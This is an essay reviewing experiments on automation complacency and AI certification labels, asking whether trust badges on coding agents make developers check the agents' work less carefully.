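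In a NASA talk, *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, Wickens (2021) gave several reasons why people handle a first failure so badly. They don't expect it, so they may not notice it. If they do, they may not understand what is wrong, because they haven't been making the decisions themselves. They may also have lost some of their skill at doing the task by hand. Wickens compared automation to a tree that falls harder the taller it is. The more of a task automation takes over, the more it helps when it works and the more it hurts when it fails.

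One experiment behind the comparison used a simulated robotic arm. Some people steered it by hand, some followed a guidance line on the screen, and some supervised an autopilot that followed the line. After several hours of practice and six trials in which everything worked, the system used wrong coordinates on the seventh, and the line led the arm into a table. The autopilot produced the best results on the routine trials and the worst on the failed one. The line alone gave some of the routine benefit and did little harm when it failed.

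A meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which Wickens also draws on, found the same trade-off. The harm seemed most likely once automation went beyond analysing information and began to choose the action, and coding agents are well past that point. People with more automation also knew less about what was going on, but Wickens acknowledges that this effect was weak and that a correlation doesn't establish the cause.

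Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such experiments can predict performance in complex workplaces at all. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, and that researchers should start by observing real work. This is a reasonable objection to using the size of a laboratory effect to predict what a company's developers will miss. It is a weaker reason to dismiss the direction of the effect, which Wickens and others have found in different tasks.

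Because of this trade-off, certification can also lead to missed failures even if supervisors never look at the badge. If an organisation lets a certified agent do more without approval, its supervisors may handle the first failure worse because they are less involved.

Better information about the task can help people cope when automation first fails. In research that Wickens describes, 48 people with air traffic control experience used an aid that recommended how to keep aircraft apart. It was perfect for several blocks and then recommended a manoeuvre into the path of another plane. People who saw the traffic only from above coped much worse with this first failure than people who also had a side view, which showed altitudes and where the recommended manoeuvre would lead. For the coding agent, the list of files to be deleted would serve the same purpose.

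### When someone else has already checked

Some supervisors will take "Certified" to mean that someone has already checked the work. In the closest experiment to this situation, *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023), 42 students searched 320 pictures of circuit boards for defects. Half worked alone. The others believed that a robot arm had already inspected each board, and they saw red marks around the defects it had supposedly found. Their screen also showed a photo of the robot and the heading "Double-Check". The robot's inspection was staged, and the researchers had placed the marks.

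The marks were perfect for the first three quarters of the session. In the last quarter, five defects had no mark. People working alone found 4.23 of these five on average, and people working after the robot found 3.30.

The pictures were blurred except for a small window that participants moved with the mouse, so the researchers could record where people looked and for how long. Both groups uncovered around 90% of each board and sped up at about the same rate, from roughly 19 seconds per picture at the start to 11 at the end. Their ratings of their own effort didn't differ significantly either. Cymek and colleagues suggest that people who followed the robot looked without seeing. They cite a study of experienced pilots, most of whom looked at the autopilot's mode display but didn't notice that the mode was wrong for the situation.

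If that is right, some measures of vigilance can miss the problem. A vendor that logged how long developers kept each edit open might find no difference between certified and uncertified agents, even though developers were catching fewer faults in the certified agents' edits. The result also complicates the attentional account, because these participants had no competing task. Cymek and colleagues instead favour social loafing, in which people put less effort into a shared task than into one they do alone.

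The evidence is fairly weak. The reported p-value of 0.029 seems to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test on the same statistic would give about 0.07. All participants were students with a background in human factors, and the comparison is based on five defects.

The robot also more than made up for the lost attention. It marked 91 of the 96 defects, so if people kept its marks, the robot and the human together missed about 1.7, compared with around 19 for people working alone. If those who followed the robot had been as attentive as those working alone, the pair would have missed only about 0.8. A badge could cause a similar loss of attention, but it can't make up for it this way because it doesn't find faults in the work on the screen.

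The experiment resembles a badge in that participants believed another party had done a check, and the screen kept reminding them of it. But the robot had supposedly inspected the same boards they were looking at, whereas a certifier has never seen the developer's files. Participants had also watched the robot get everything right for three blocks, and the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from that record and how much from knowing that the robot had gone first.

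Studies of people checking each other's work suggest that a colleague's track record strongly affects how carefully people check. In one experiment that Cymek describes, people who proofread a document after a highly reliable colleague spent less time on it and missed more errors, but people who followed a less reliable colleague did not. In another, set in a simulated chemical plant, people checked less when they could see a reliable partner's results, and found fewer quality defects. They didn't put the saved effort into their other task.

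However, people who check less don't always miss more. In Cymek's own experiment, 40 people worked in pairs to search images that resembled breast scans. The second inspectors, who saw the first inspectors' marks, spent less time searching but found about as many targets and raised fewer false alarms. The pairs also found more targets than people working alone.

A reputation may have little effect once people see the work for themselves. Cymek describes an experiment in which people searched ultrasound images of a copper component for flaws after a first inspector had checked them. The researchers told some people that this inspector was highly experienced and told the others only that the inspector was another person. The first inspector caught just 66% of the flaws, and both groups could see this as they worked. The two groups detected flaws about equally well, so the inspector's visible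 mistakes seem to have mattered more than the description. Supervisors of a good AI agent will rarely be corrected so quickly, because the agent makes few mistakes and they may not notice those.

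## What changes when people are told beforehand how reliable a system is?

A trust badge, like the description of the first inspector as highly experienced, is a claim people see before they have much experience to judge it by.

Researchers have tested the effect of such claims by giving people the same system with different descriptions. These experiments are closer to a test of a badge than the cockpit studies are. But none of the systems was an AI agent, and people often read the description only once, whereas a badge stays on the screen.

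### A reassuring introduction to an automated car

The most direct evidence on vigilance comes from a driving simulator study. In *Introduction matters*, Körber, Baseler and Bengler (2018) had 40 people take a 17-minute motorway drive in a car with conditional automation, meaning that the car drives itself and the driver may do other things but must take over when necessary. Everyone used the same car, but before the drive one group received an introduction that promoted trust by presenting the benefits of automated driving, while the other received one that lowered trust by reminding them of what could go wrong.

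For parts of the drive, participants had a task unrelated to driving, and the researchers recorded where people looked. The group with the reassuring introduction looked less at the road and the instruments and more at the other task. Across the experiment, people who reported more trust in the car also watched the road less.

The car then approached an obstacle that it would hit unless the driver took over. The reassured drivers took 1.15 seconds longer on average to do so, during which a car at 120 km/h travels about 38 metres. Their smallest margin before a collision was 0.93 seconds shorter. Six of them hit the obstacle, and nobody in the other group did. Assuming groups of 20, all six collisions would have fallen in one group only about 2% of the time if the introductions had made no difference.

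So a few minutes of information changed people's behaviour as well as their trust. But there was no neutral introduction, so it is unclear whether the praise relaxed the first group or the warning alerted the second. Comparing praise with a neutral introduction matters most here, because a badge adds praise to a screen that would otherwise show nothing about the agent's standing.

The drivers were also allowed to look away, because such a car is supposed to alert them when they need to take over. A coding agent that is about to delete the wrong folder usually doesn't detect the mistake, so it doesn't alert the developer. A developer who is looking elsewhere may therefore have no chance to react, however fast they are.

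In two other situations, where taking over was optional, the reassured drivers had 3.65 to five times higher odds of overruling the car, according to the paper's abstract. This result is hard to interpret because it fits badly with their greater trust, and because in a secondary account of the study the other group took control more often. The eye movements and collisions are safer to rely on.

In *Effects of automation trust in drivers' visual distraction during automation*, a low-trust group scanned driving-related areas more often and reported a higher workload than a high-trust group, who spent more time watching videos. Introducing a reliable system in a way that frightens people could therefore tire them out for little benefit.

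### Calling the same aid expert or novice

Spain (2009), in *The Effects of Automation Expertise, System Confidence, and Image Quality on Trust*, tested something closer to a badge. In the experiment, 115 participants searched simulated radar images for enemy vehicles and soldiers. Spain excluded nine who gave the same answer throughout, leaving 80 who had an automated aid and 26 who worked without one.

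Half of those with an aid read that it was called "Contrast Detector", came from a small technical college, used "relatively ineffective" algorithms, and had not met the standard for military systems in recent tests. The others read that theirs was called "Super Contrast Detector", was made by the nation's top military research firm, set the standard for military systems, and was already in use in the Middle East. They all had to answer questions about the description correctly before starting. The two aids were identical except for their descriptions.

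Each image appeared for one second. The aid then reported that a target could be present, along with its confidence level, and the participant decided whether there was one. Participants gained a point for a right answer, lost one for a wrong answer, and learned after each answer whether it was right.

| Measure | "Expert" aid | "Novice" aid |
|---|---|---|
| Trust before use (seven-point scale) | 4.82 | 3.64 |
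| Trust after use (same scale) | 3.31 | 2.84 |
| Share of the aid's reports that people followed | 58% | 52% |
| False alarms, as a share of images without a target | 51% | 45% |

People followed the supposed expert more often, including when it was wrong, and their overall scores were not significantly better. In signal detection terms, the description shifted their criterion. Following this aid meant raising an alarm, so extra trust led to more false alarms. A coding agent normally presents its work as correct, so extra trust in it would lead developers to miss more faults.

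The description mattered most when people had little other information. When the images were badly distorted and the aid was 50% confident, people with the "expert" aid reported a target 64% of the time, although only half of those images contained one. Similarly, a developer who can't easily read a database script may rely on the badge more for that script than for a change to a web page.

Spain's experiment can't show whether a label makes people check less closely. The image vanished before the aid's advice appeared, so participants couldn't check it more or less closely depending on who gave the advice. The "novice" description was also openly damning, and no group had an aid without a description; the 26 people without an aid are not an equivalent comparison. As in the driving study, the effect may therefore come from the praise, the criticism or both.

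A 1999 experiment by Dijkstra, which Spain describes, hints that a label can also reduce effort. Dijkstra gave people three law cases, a lawyer's notes that were always right, and advice from an "expert" computer system that was always wrong. People relied too much on the system, and those who did put in less mental effort than those who relied on the notes. However, Dijkstra didn't test the same system under a less authoritative name, so the label may not have been the reason.

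### Telling people how often or when a system fails

Unlike praise, a failure rate gives a supervisor a number to calculate with, and Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) tested whether people can use one. Participants used a simulated version of a rifle-mounted aid that helps soldiers avoid shooting their own side. The aid signals the target, and a device on a friendly soldier's helmet answers. If no answer comes, the aid shows "unknown", and the target may be an enemy or a friend whose device isn't working.

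Twenty-four people used the aid at different levels of reliability, and half of them knew the level. Wang and colleagues measured reliance by the shift in people's response bias, which is how readily they treated a target as hostile. People who knew the reliability adjusted their bias to it more appropriately than people who had to work it out. The theory recommends this change in criterion, and it happened because the information was true and specific enough to act on.

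How the reliability figure is displayed also matters. Bryant (2009), in *Combat Identification (15au)*, summarises a Canadian defence project on aids like this one. In one experiment, people told targets apart better when a graphic that degraded with the aid's reliability replaced other ways of showing it. They also relied on the aid more appropriately when its reliability was shown as part of the main display rather than separately. The project found that people's trust in such aids guided how they used them, even though that trust wasn't necessarily well calibrated.

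Bagheri and Jamieson instead told participants how the automation's reliability depended on the context, so they knew when failures were more likely. The study used a flight simulation like those in the cockpit experiments. Participants detected more of the failures, with no noticeable decline on their other tasks.

Knowing when a system fails can help people much more than knowing how often it fails, and the word "Certified" conveys neither. A developer who knows that an agent's faults cluster in its database work can catch more of them with the same amount of reading, whereas an overall failure rate doesn't show where to look.

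More appropriate reliance doesn't guarantee better detection, though. Spain's participants saw accurate figures for the aid's confidence in each report, but they were no better at telling targets from clutter than people who worked without an aid. Spain notes that Jamieson and Wang found much the same in 2007.

These experiments suggest that specific, true information helps people rely on a system appropriately, while general praise makes them follow it more or watch it less. None of them compared the two directly by telling one group a system's failure rate, praising the same system to another group, and counting what each group missed. Differences between the studies' tasks could therefore explain part of the contrast. Specific information can also be false, and a supervisor who acts on a false number will misdirect their attention with more confidence.

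### How long a first description lasts

In Spain's experiment, the description's effect lasted the whole hour. People trusted and followed the "expert" more throughout the 192 images, although the gap in overall trust ratings narrowed from 1.18 points before use to 0.47 after it.

In two earlier experiments that Spain summarises, such effects wore off. Madhavan and Wiegmann (2007) had people screen luggage for contraband over 200 trials with advice from a "novice" or an "expert", which was right on either 70% or 90% of trials. When the adviser was automated and 70% reliable, people at first followed the "expert" more. The difference faded as they learned how good the advice was, and by the end they followed the "novice" more. Mayer (2008) told people to expect good, standard or poor performance from a warehouse management system. Those told to expect good performance depended on the system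 more, but only during the first session.

Spain attributes the conflict to how the two aids reported targets. The earlier luggage adviser declared each target present or absent, so its mistakes were obvious. The radar aid only reported, with a degree of confidence, that a target *could* be present, so its mistakes were hard to identify. Another possible explanation is that every report on the "expert" screen began with the name "Super-Detector", so participants saw the claim again each time they had to decide. A badge in the corner of a panel is a similar reminder.

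The reversal in the luggage experiment occurred even though the two advisers were equally good. A common explanation is that people expect an expert machine to be nearly perfect and judge its errors more harshly. If that applies to agents, a badge that overstates an agent's reliability could lead developers to trust the agent too little and waste time redoing correct work.

But the reversal may depend on how often the system fails. When the luggage adviser was right 90% of the time, people still considered the "expert" more reliable than the "novice" after using it. When it was right 70% of the time, they considered the "novice" more reliable. Over 200 trials, the 90% adviser made about 20 mistakes and the 70% adviser made about 60. A coding agent that fails on 2% of its actions would make about four mistakes in 200 actions.

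A simple model shows why this should matter. Suppose that a developer treats a claim about an agent as if it were experience of their own, equivalent to having watched *n* actions with a failure rate of *q*. After *m* further actions, in which the developer notices *k* failures, their estimate of the failure rate is:

estimated failure rate = (nq + k) / (n + m)

Suppose a badge influences a developer's estimate of an agent's failure rate as much as watching 100 actions with one failure would. The agent actually fails on 8% of its actions, and the developer catches half of those failures. After 100 actions, the developer has noticed about four failures and estimates a failure rate of 2.5%. After 400, the estimate is 3.4%. It will never rise above 4%, because the developer counts missed failures as successes. With the same badge, if the system were wrong 30% of the time and participants learned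 the right answer after each trial, their estimate would pass 15% within 100 trials. Experiments with frequent, visible errors therefore probably overstate how fast experience would correct the impression left by a badge on a good agent.

Not all experiments find that experience with a system outweighs what people were told about it, even when they have had plenty of experience. Merritt and Ilgen (2008) described a luggage-screening system to people in detail, as either accurate and dependable or inaccurate and prone to breakdowns. In a questionnaire after the task, people's beliefs about the system's characteristics explained their trust better than its actual characteristics did.

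In an early study, *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) ran large randomised experiments that varied a model's stated accuracy on test data and the accuracy people then observed in practice. They measured trust by asking people about it and by counting how often people changed their own prediction to match the model's. Both kinds of accuracy affected trust, and the effect of the stated figure could change depending on what people observed. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, later added the model's confidence in each prediction. Stated and observed accuracy generally had a larger effect than confidence on whether people followed the model, especially once they had seen it perform.

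These participants made their own predictions before they saw the model's, which supervisors of agents rarely do. A developer who hands a task to an agent has no answer of their own to compare with the result, so they have to look for failures deliberately. Because of the badge, they may already believe there are few to find.

### Experience without knowing who was right

In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effect of what people hear at the start from the effect of what they experience later. They showed 418 people in the UK the output of an AI system that looks for melanoma in pictures of skin. One group saw no example predictions beforehand. Three other groups saw two confident examples, two unconfident ones, or one of each. A fifth group saw one of each and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture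 could change the prediction a lot.

Each person then judged one of five sets of 15 cases, which differed in how often the AI was right. They rated their trust in each prediction and estimated its accuracy, with a bonus for the best estimates. Ventura and colleagues defined calibration as the distance between these ratings and measures of the AI's real performance.

Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people see matter more than what they are told beforehand. The set of cases explained on average 31% of the variation in how well people's trust in the predictions was calibrated, while the introductions added about 3%. Confident and unconfident examples led to about the same ratings. Only the warning about small changes to the picture had an effect compared with no examples, and only in some analyses.

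The figures support that conclusion less well than they seem to. If everybody rated every prediction at 70, and the AI was right on 70% of the cases in one set and 50% in another, calibration would be perfect for the first set and 20 points off for the second. The set would then explain all the variation in calibration, even though nobody had learned anything. When Ventura and colleagues analysed the ratings themselves, rather than their distance from the AI's performance, the set of cases explained only about 6% of the variation in trust and the introductions a further 5%.

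Calibration also didn't improve over the 15 cases. This may be because only the researchers knew the correct diagnoses. People saw scores and highlighted pictures but apparently never found out whether the AI had been right. A developer who reads an agent's reports for a month without opening a log is in a similar position. The study therefore doesn't contradict the luggage experiment, in which people could learn how good the advice was.

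The study provides only indirect evidence about vigilance, because participants had to look at every case and never had to decide whether to follow a prediction. Their ratings of trust, trustworthiness and accuracy also rose and fell together so closely that they may not have distinguished between the three.

### What a warning does to the first failure

Advance information can also change how people react to a failure. Kraus, Scholz and colleagues (2019), in *The More You Know*, ran two driving-simulator studies in which people repeatedly rated their trust in an automated car. Trust climbed while the car drove well, dropped after a malfunction and recovered as the car drove on without errors. In the second study, trust didn't drop after a malfunction among people who had been told beforehand why malfunctions might happen and how the car would bring itself to safety.

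An expectation violation is a gap that a person notices between expected and actual performance. The warned drivers already expected that the car might malfunction, so the malfunction gave them less reason to change their minds. This could be a sign of good calibration, since their trust already allowed for failures. It could also be a drawback if people need a shock to start paying attention. Kraus and colleagues mainly asked people about their attitudes, so we can't tell from their result which interpretation is right.

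Another driving study, *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025), did record monitoring. Participants completed three simulated drives, the last of which included an automation failure. They monitored the car more when the risk was high. They also monitored it more as soon as the failure began, but only until it ended, and their trust recovered fully over time. A developer who catches a certified agent making a mistake may likewise read the next few commands carefully and soon go back to checking as much as before.

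## Do certification labels on AI systems lower people's vigilance?

In one experiment, a certification label on an AI system slightly lowered people's vigilance ratings before they had used the system, but had no direct effect once they had used it. Other studies disagree about whether labels raise trust. This evidence is more direct than the driving and radar experiments because it all concerns AI systems, but none of the participants supervised an agent while it worked.

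### A certified system for identifying bacteria

Magdalena Wischnewski, Alisa Scharmann, Annika Ridder and Nicole Krämer presented the experiment in April 2026 at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction. They had 644 people identify bacterial infestations online with the help of an AI system. Some people used a certified system and others an uncertified one, and the system's reliability also varied. OwnYourAI, an AI consultancy, gives the main results in a summary with the same title as the study, *Certified But Imperfect*.

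The certificate raised people's trust in the system and lowered their vigilance before they used it. On average, they rated their trust at 3.53 for the certified system and 3.19 for the uncertified one. They rated their vigilance at 3.67 with the certificate and 3.87 without it.

OwnYourAI describes the second result as a 5.2% reduction in vigilance. People had not checked anything when they gave these ratings, so the figure can only reflect how watchful they felt or meant to be, not a 5.2% drop in checking.

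They probably came from the Trust in AI Scale, a questionnaire Wischnewski helped develop, although OwnYourAI doesn't name the instrument. *Development and validation of the Trust in AI Scale (TAIS)* lists vigilance as one of the scale's dimensions, along with ability, integrity, transparency, unbiasedness and global trust.

The drop is also small. A randomly chosen person who saw the certificate would have a lower vigilance rating than a randomly chosen person who didn't about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the certificate had no effect. This estimate assumes that vigilance ratings varied between people about as much as similar ratings did in another study with some of the same questions, where the standard deviation was about 0.73.

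Average vigilance could fall by 0.20 because everyone became slightly less watchful, or because one person in ten dropped by two points and nobody else changed. For a company with a hundred developers supervising agents, the second pattern would probably be worse, because developers who stop reading catch almost nothing, while those who read slightly less carefully still catch most of what they would have caught.

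After people had used the system, certification no longer directly affected their trust or vigilance. The strongest influence on both was how reliable the system had been. Similarly, in the luggage-screening experiment, people stopped favouring the "expert" adviser as they learned how good its advice was.

The result is reassuring for systems whose errors people can see. But a good coding agent makes few visible mistakes, so a certificate could influence a developer's expectations for much longer.

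### When a certified system disappoints people

Certification also affected trust indirectly, through expectation violation. When the system was unreliable, people were more disappointed by the certified version than the uncertified one, and people who were more disappointed tended to trust the system less.

A made-up example shows why this could happen. Suppose a system is right 60% of the time. For someone who expected 80%, the shortfall is 20 percentage points. If a certificate had led the same person to expect 90%, the shortfall would be 30 points, although the system performed no worse. RC Trust (2026), the German research centre where Wischnewski works, describes the finding as certification raising people's expectations beyond what a certificate can guarantee.

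A certificate can affect trust indirectly, through disappointment, even if it has no direct effect. The direct effect is the influence that remains after the analysis accounts for disappointment. The evidence for the indirect effect is weaker than the evidence from ratings made before use, because researchers can randomly assign certificates but not disappointment. People who disliked the system for some other reason may have reported both more disappointment and less trust, which would make the link between the two look stronger than it is.

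Disappointment in a certified agent could make its supervisor more vigilant. A developer who catches a certified agent deleting the wrong folder may read its next commands more closely than they would have read an uncertified agent's. The certificate would then lower vigilance until the developer first notices a failure, and raise it afterwards. This is a guess, because OwnYourAI reports the indirect effect only for trust.

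### Following correct advice more often

The certificate affected behaviour as well as ratings. People using the unreliable system followed its correct advice more often when it was certified. OwnYourAI treats this as an improvement in appropriate reliance, and in one sense it was, because people who reject a poor system's good advice lose the benefit of it.

The measure was "relative AI reliance". Researchers usually calculate it as the share of cases in which a person switches to the AI's answer, counting only cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right. A companion measure is the share of cases in which the person keeps their own answer when they were right at first and the AI was wrong. OwnYourAI gives no result for these cases, although resisting a wrong output is the part of the task most like catching an agent's failures.

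People can follow more correct advice without getting better at telling good advice from bad. Suppose a system gives 100 pieces of advice, 60 of them right, and a certificate makes people 10 percentage points more likely to follow any piece. They now follow six more correct pieces and four more incorrect ones. If people are right whenever they reject wrong advice, they get two more answers right overall, even though they catch four fewer errors. In signal detection terms, the certificate has shifted their criterion without changing their sensitivity.

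That would be a good trade in a task where every answer counts equally, but when a developer is supervising database commands, four more errors could do far more harm than six needless interruptions.

### A certified program for investing money

Tausch and colleagues expected certification and formal verification to raise trust, but found almost no difference. They had 520 people in Germany imagine inheriting €100,000 and decide how much to hand to an adviser at an online bank, who would invest it without further approval. For one group, the adviser was a program called FinBot, described without any information about its quality. For a second group, FinBot was certified by the TÜV, a testing organisation that Germans know from car inspections. A third group read that engineers had formally verified FinBot. The remaining participants had a certified human adviser.

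| | No quality information | Certified | Formally verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust (five-point scale) | 3.16 | 3.06 | 3.04 |
| Mistrust (five-point scale) | 3.97 | 3.93 | 3.92 |
| Mean sum handed over | €51,673 | €54,454 | €56,020 |
| Median sum handed over | €50,000 | €50,000 | €65,000 |

None of the differences between the three programs in the table is statistically significant. But Tausch and colleagues take the higher median for the verified program as a hint that assurance affects behaviour, perhaps unconsciously, without affecting the trust people report. The sums vary too much to support much of a conclusion. Their standard deviation was about €31,000, so the true mean for the verified program could plausibly be anywhere from €3,000 below to €12,000 above the mean for the program without quality information. People also favoured round sums, so a few different choices can shift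 the median a lot.

The mistrust ratings that Tausch and colleagues report are probably vigilance ratings. They list five vigilance questions from the Trust in AI Scale among their measures, but no mistrust questions, and then report results for mistrust and none for vigilance. If so, certification lowered vigilance by only 0.04 points in this experiment, compared with 0.20 in the bacteria experiment.

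The mistrust results don't necessarily conflict. With about 130 people in each group, the true effect on mistrust could plausibly be anything from a fall of 0.22 to a rise of 0.14, which includes a fall of 0.20. The trust results are harder to reconcile, because the plausible range is from a fall of 0.31 to a rise of 0.11, which excludes the rise of 0.34 that people reported before using the certified bacteria system.

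If mistrust does mean vigilance, the study also shows that trust and vigilance are not simply opposites. Their correlation was only −0.27, and the average participant scored above the midpoint of the scale on both. Many people apparently thought fairly well of the adviser and still believed it needed watching.

People did feel they understood the program better when it was verified, rating the clarity of their understanding at 3.30, compared with 2.95 for people without quality information. They had learned what the proof was supposed to guarantee but little about how FinBot chooses investments. A supervisor who feels that they understand an agent may see less need to check what it does, even if they don't trust it more. The study didn't test this, and the amount of money people handed over measures their willingness to delegate, not how closely they would have watched the program.

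Participants then read one sentence about how the investment had done over five years. Half were told it had gained 10% a year, and the other half that it had lost 3% a year. Although the text attributed the result partly to the market, people rated the adviser's dependability at 4.91 out of 7 after a gain and 3.42 after a loss, a much larger difference than any certificate or proof had made.

Tausch and colleagues expected certified and verified advisers to lose more trust after a loss, as the certified bacteria system apparently did, but they found no clear sign of this. Trust fell by somewhat different amounts for the four advisers, and the human adviser seemed to lose the most, but no two advisers differed significantly. Reading about a loss that the market might have caused is probably less disappointing than seeing a system give wrong answers.

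### Other seals that made little difference

Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues tested whether seals could raise people's trust in AI systems in an earlier study, *In seal we trust?* (2024). In general they didn't, but trust did rise among people who trusted the institution that issued the seal. This makes sense if people treat a seal as testimony, since testimony from a source you doubt gives you little reason to change your mind. Personality may also partly explain the result. People who trust institutions may be more willing to accept reassurance of any kind, so we can't conclude that a seal from a more respected issuer would have persuaded the others.

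Participants wanted formal verification the most, although they understood its seals the least. Wanting a seal is therefore poor evidence that people could interpret it. Similarly, Tausch and colleagues cite a survey in which about 71% of investors with experience of professional certification programs called certification very important in choosing a financial adviser. In their own study, however, certification barely affected what participants did with the money.

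Szymczyk, Szczuka and colleagues (2025), in *Explained or Certified?*, tested a seal on a system that people actually used, though for a very minor decision. The 436 participants told an AI breakfast guide about their preferences and dietary restrictions. They then saw an explanation of how it worked, a seal, both or neither. According to OwnYourAI's summary of the paper, average trust was 3.86 with the seal and 3.89 with neither. The seal also made almost no difference to people's sense of understanding, which was 3.34 with it and 3.35 without.

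Explanations improved people's understanding more than the seal did. People who saw an explanation scored 0.62 points higher on an 11-point test of how the guide worked, although they trusted it no more. Those who saw both the explanation and the seal scored highest, averaging 8.75 points compared with 8.50 for the explanation alone. OwnYourAI suggests that the seal may have drawn attention to the explanation. The difference is small and could be due to chance, but the idea is worth testing on agents, because a badge that led developers to read a list of known weaknesses would help them check in the right places.

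### Labels that raised trust and willingness to use AI

Two groups of researchers found that labels raise trust. Scharowski and colleagues interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 others, chosen to match the census, for *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023). In the survey, labels significantly increased trust and willingness to use AI in both low-stakes and high-stakes situations, with a larger increase when the stakes were high.

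In the interviews, labels reassured people about privacy and data protection but were less able to address concerns about how well a system performed. For an agent's supervisor, performance is usually the bigger concern. A developer who sees "Certified" and worries less about where their code is stored has no reason to read the agent's commands less carefully. But they might do so anyway, because a one-word badge doesn't distinguish data protection from performance.

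*Beyond Black Boxes* (De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies in which people read scenarios about AI systems with and without a label. A simple label increased people's trust in the system and their intention to use it, at both low and high stakes. A label that listed principles of trustworthy AI had a stronger effect than one that didn't.

The study distinguishes cognitive trust, a judgement that the system is competent and reliable, from affective trust, which is more like an emotional bond. The label raised both, but its effect on wanting to use the system came mainly through cognitive trust. People therefore seem to have read the label as evidence of competence. This inference is the most likely to reduce checking, and many certificates, such as those that cover only a company's management process, don't support it.

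The stronger effect of the longer label is also a reason for caution, because detail about principles could make a label more persuasive without making it more useful. A list of principles such as fairness and human control doesn't help people predict which command will fail. In the earlier experiments on reliability information, detail helped when it told people how often or when a system failed.

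Scharowski and colleagues surveyed a sample that reflected the population, while de Almeida and colleagues recruited the 128 participants in their first study through social media and direct messages. Those 128 participants had an average age of 28, and most lived in Germany. Neither group had participants work with an AI system that could make mistakes in front of them.

### What a label does to systems without one

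De Almeida and colleagues also found that seeing a labelled system reduced people's trust in an unlabelled one and their intention to use it. A label on one agent could therefore affect how a developer supervises an unlabelled agent used alongside it.

This could help. In the earlier two-agent example, fewer failures got through when the developer checked the certified agent less and the other agent more. If the missing badge makes the developer suspicious of the other agent, some of that shift might happen by itself. But people in the study were also less willing to use the unlabelled system. A developer who reacts that way would move work to the certified agent, which might then handle more of the dangerous jobs while being checked less.

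Whether people are right to be suspicious of an uncertified agent depends on how common certification is. Suppose that half of all agents are good and half are poor. If 90% of the good ones and 20% of the poor ones have a certificate, an agent without one has only an 11% chance of being good. If certification is new, and only 10% of good agents and 2% of poor ones have it, an agent without a certificate still has a 48% chance, barely below the 50% for agents overall. Agents with a certificate are about equally likely to be good in both cases (82% and 83%). While certification schemes are new, many good agents will not have a certificate.

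A graded label avoids part of this problem because a poor system gets a visible low grade instead of no label. *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products* (Pfeuffer, 2026) compared traffic-light labels on hypothetical AI products with no label at all. This comparison can separate how much a green label reassures people from how much a red one alarms them. The driving and radar experiments could not do this because they had no neutral condition. However, the study is about how people perceive products, and a red label might put a buyer off an agent without making existing users read its commands.

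### Why the studies disagree

The conflicting results are more likely to come from differences in what participants saw and did than from differences between research teams, because Wischnewski worked on both the bacteria experiment and the three studies that found little or no effect on trust.

One possible explanation is the "trust tipping point" that Tausch and colleagues describe, where a label raises trust in a system people doubt but adds nothing once they consider it trustworthy enough. This could explain the result for the breakfast guide, which people rated 3.89 for trust without any seal. It can't explain why certification worked for the bacteria system but not for FinBot. Assuming both studies used the same scale, people trusted those two systems almost equally without a certificate (3.19 and 3.16), so certification had about as much room to raise trust in one as in the other.

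Whether people used a system or only imagined using it doesn't explain the differing results either. In the studies of imagined use, labels raised trust in de Almeida and colleagues' scenarios but not in Tausch and colleagues' hypothetical investment. Among the systems people used, a certificate raised trust in the bacteria identifier but not in the breakfast guide.

Timing explains the mixed results better. The certificate raised trust in the bacteria system before people had used it, but had no direct effect afterwards. People rated the breakfast guide only after using it, when the label might already have lost its influence. In the scenario studies that found an effect, people had no experience of the system to weigh against the label. FinBot doesn't fit this explanation, because the certificate made no difference even though people rated FinBot before they learned how their investment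 had done.

The stakes may have contributed. Choosing breakfast matters little, and Scharowski and colleagues found stronger effects when more was at stake. €100,000 is a lot of money, but people who will never receive it have little reason to study the adviser's credentials. If labels do matter more at high stakes, that would be a problem for supervision, because they would have the most influence where a missed failure does the most harm. But high stakes also make people more watchful in general, so the net effect on checking could go either way.

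A respected issuer isn't enough to make a seal work. The breakfast guide's seal was new and had no reputation, which fits the 2024 finding that seals worked on people who trusted the issuer. But the TÜV is one of the most familiar certifiers in Germany, and its certificate had no effect for FinBot.

The wording of FinBot's certificate may best explain that exception. Participants read that the TÜV had tested the program and that it met the necessary standards, but also that "this does not ensure that FinBot functions correctly". This disclaimer is accurate, but few real badges include one like it. If it cancelled the reassurance, a label that states its limits may leave trust roughly unchanged, and some of the increases in trust in other studies may have come from people reading more into a label than it meant. The study can't confirm this because everyone who saw the certificate also saw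 the disclaimer. A simple experiment could test it by showing the same certificate with and without that sentence.

Even if these explanations are right, they are about trust, not vigilance. The six studies measured ratings, intentions, amounts of imaginary money and, in the bacteria experiment, whether people followed correct advice. None counted how many of an agent's failures people missed with and without a label. The evidence is enough to take the risk to vigilance seriously, but too limited to show how large it is or whether it lasts beyond the first few hours of work.

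### What experts and lay people expect of a certificate

People's expectations of certification also depend on how much they know about it. Gaballah, Cetinkaya and colleagues interviewed 15 experts and 15 lay users for *Certified AI System = Trustworthy?*, another CHI 2026 paper. According to OwnYourAI, the lay users were more positive about certification, but both groups preferred independent certifiers.

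Experts wanted the assessment repeated after updates, while lay users favoured repeating it yearly. A supervisor who shares the lay users' view could assume that a certificate less than a year old is still valid, and see no reason to check the system more closely after an update.

Both groups thought that high-risk systems need mandatory certification for their particular context, with real-world tests and frequent verification. For AI that supports medical decisions, the experts also suggested that certifiers assess the doctor and the system together, since the patient's outcome depends on both.

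The same approach would suit agents. A certifier could plant faults in a coding agent's work, show it to developers in the finished interface with the badge displayed, and count how many faults they catch. The certificate would then cover the supervisor's vigilance as well as the agent's behaviour, including any reduction in vigilance caused by the badge.

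## What have trust marks done on websites, in browsers and in software stores?

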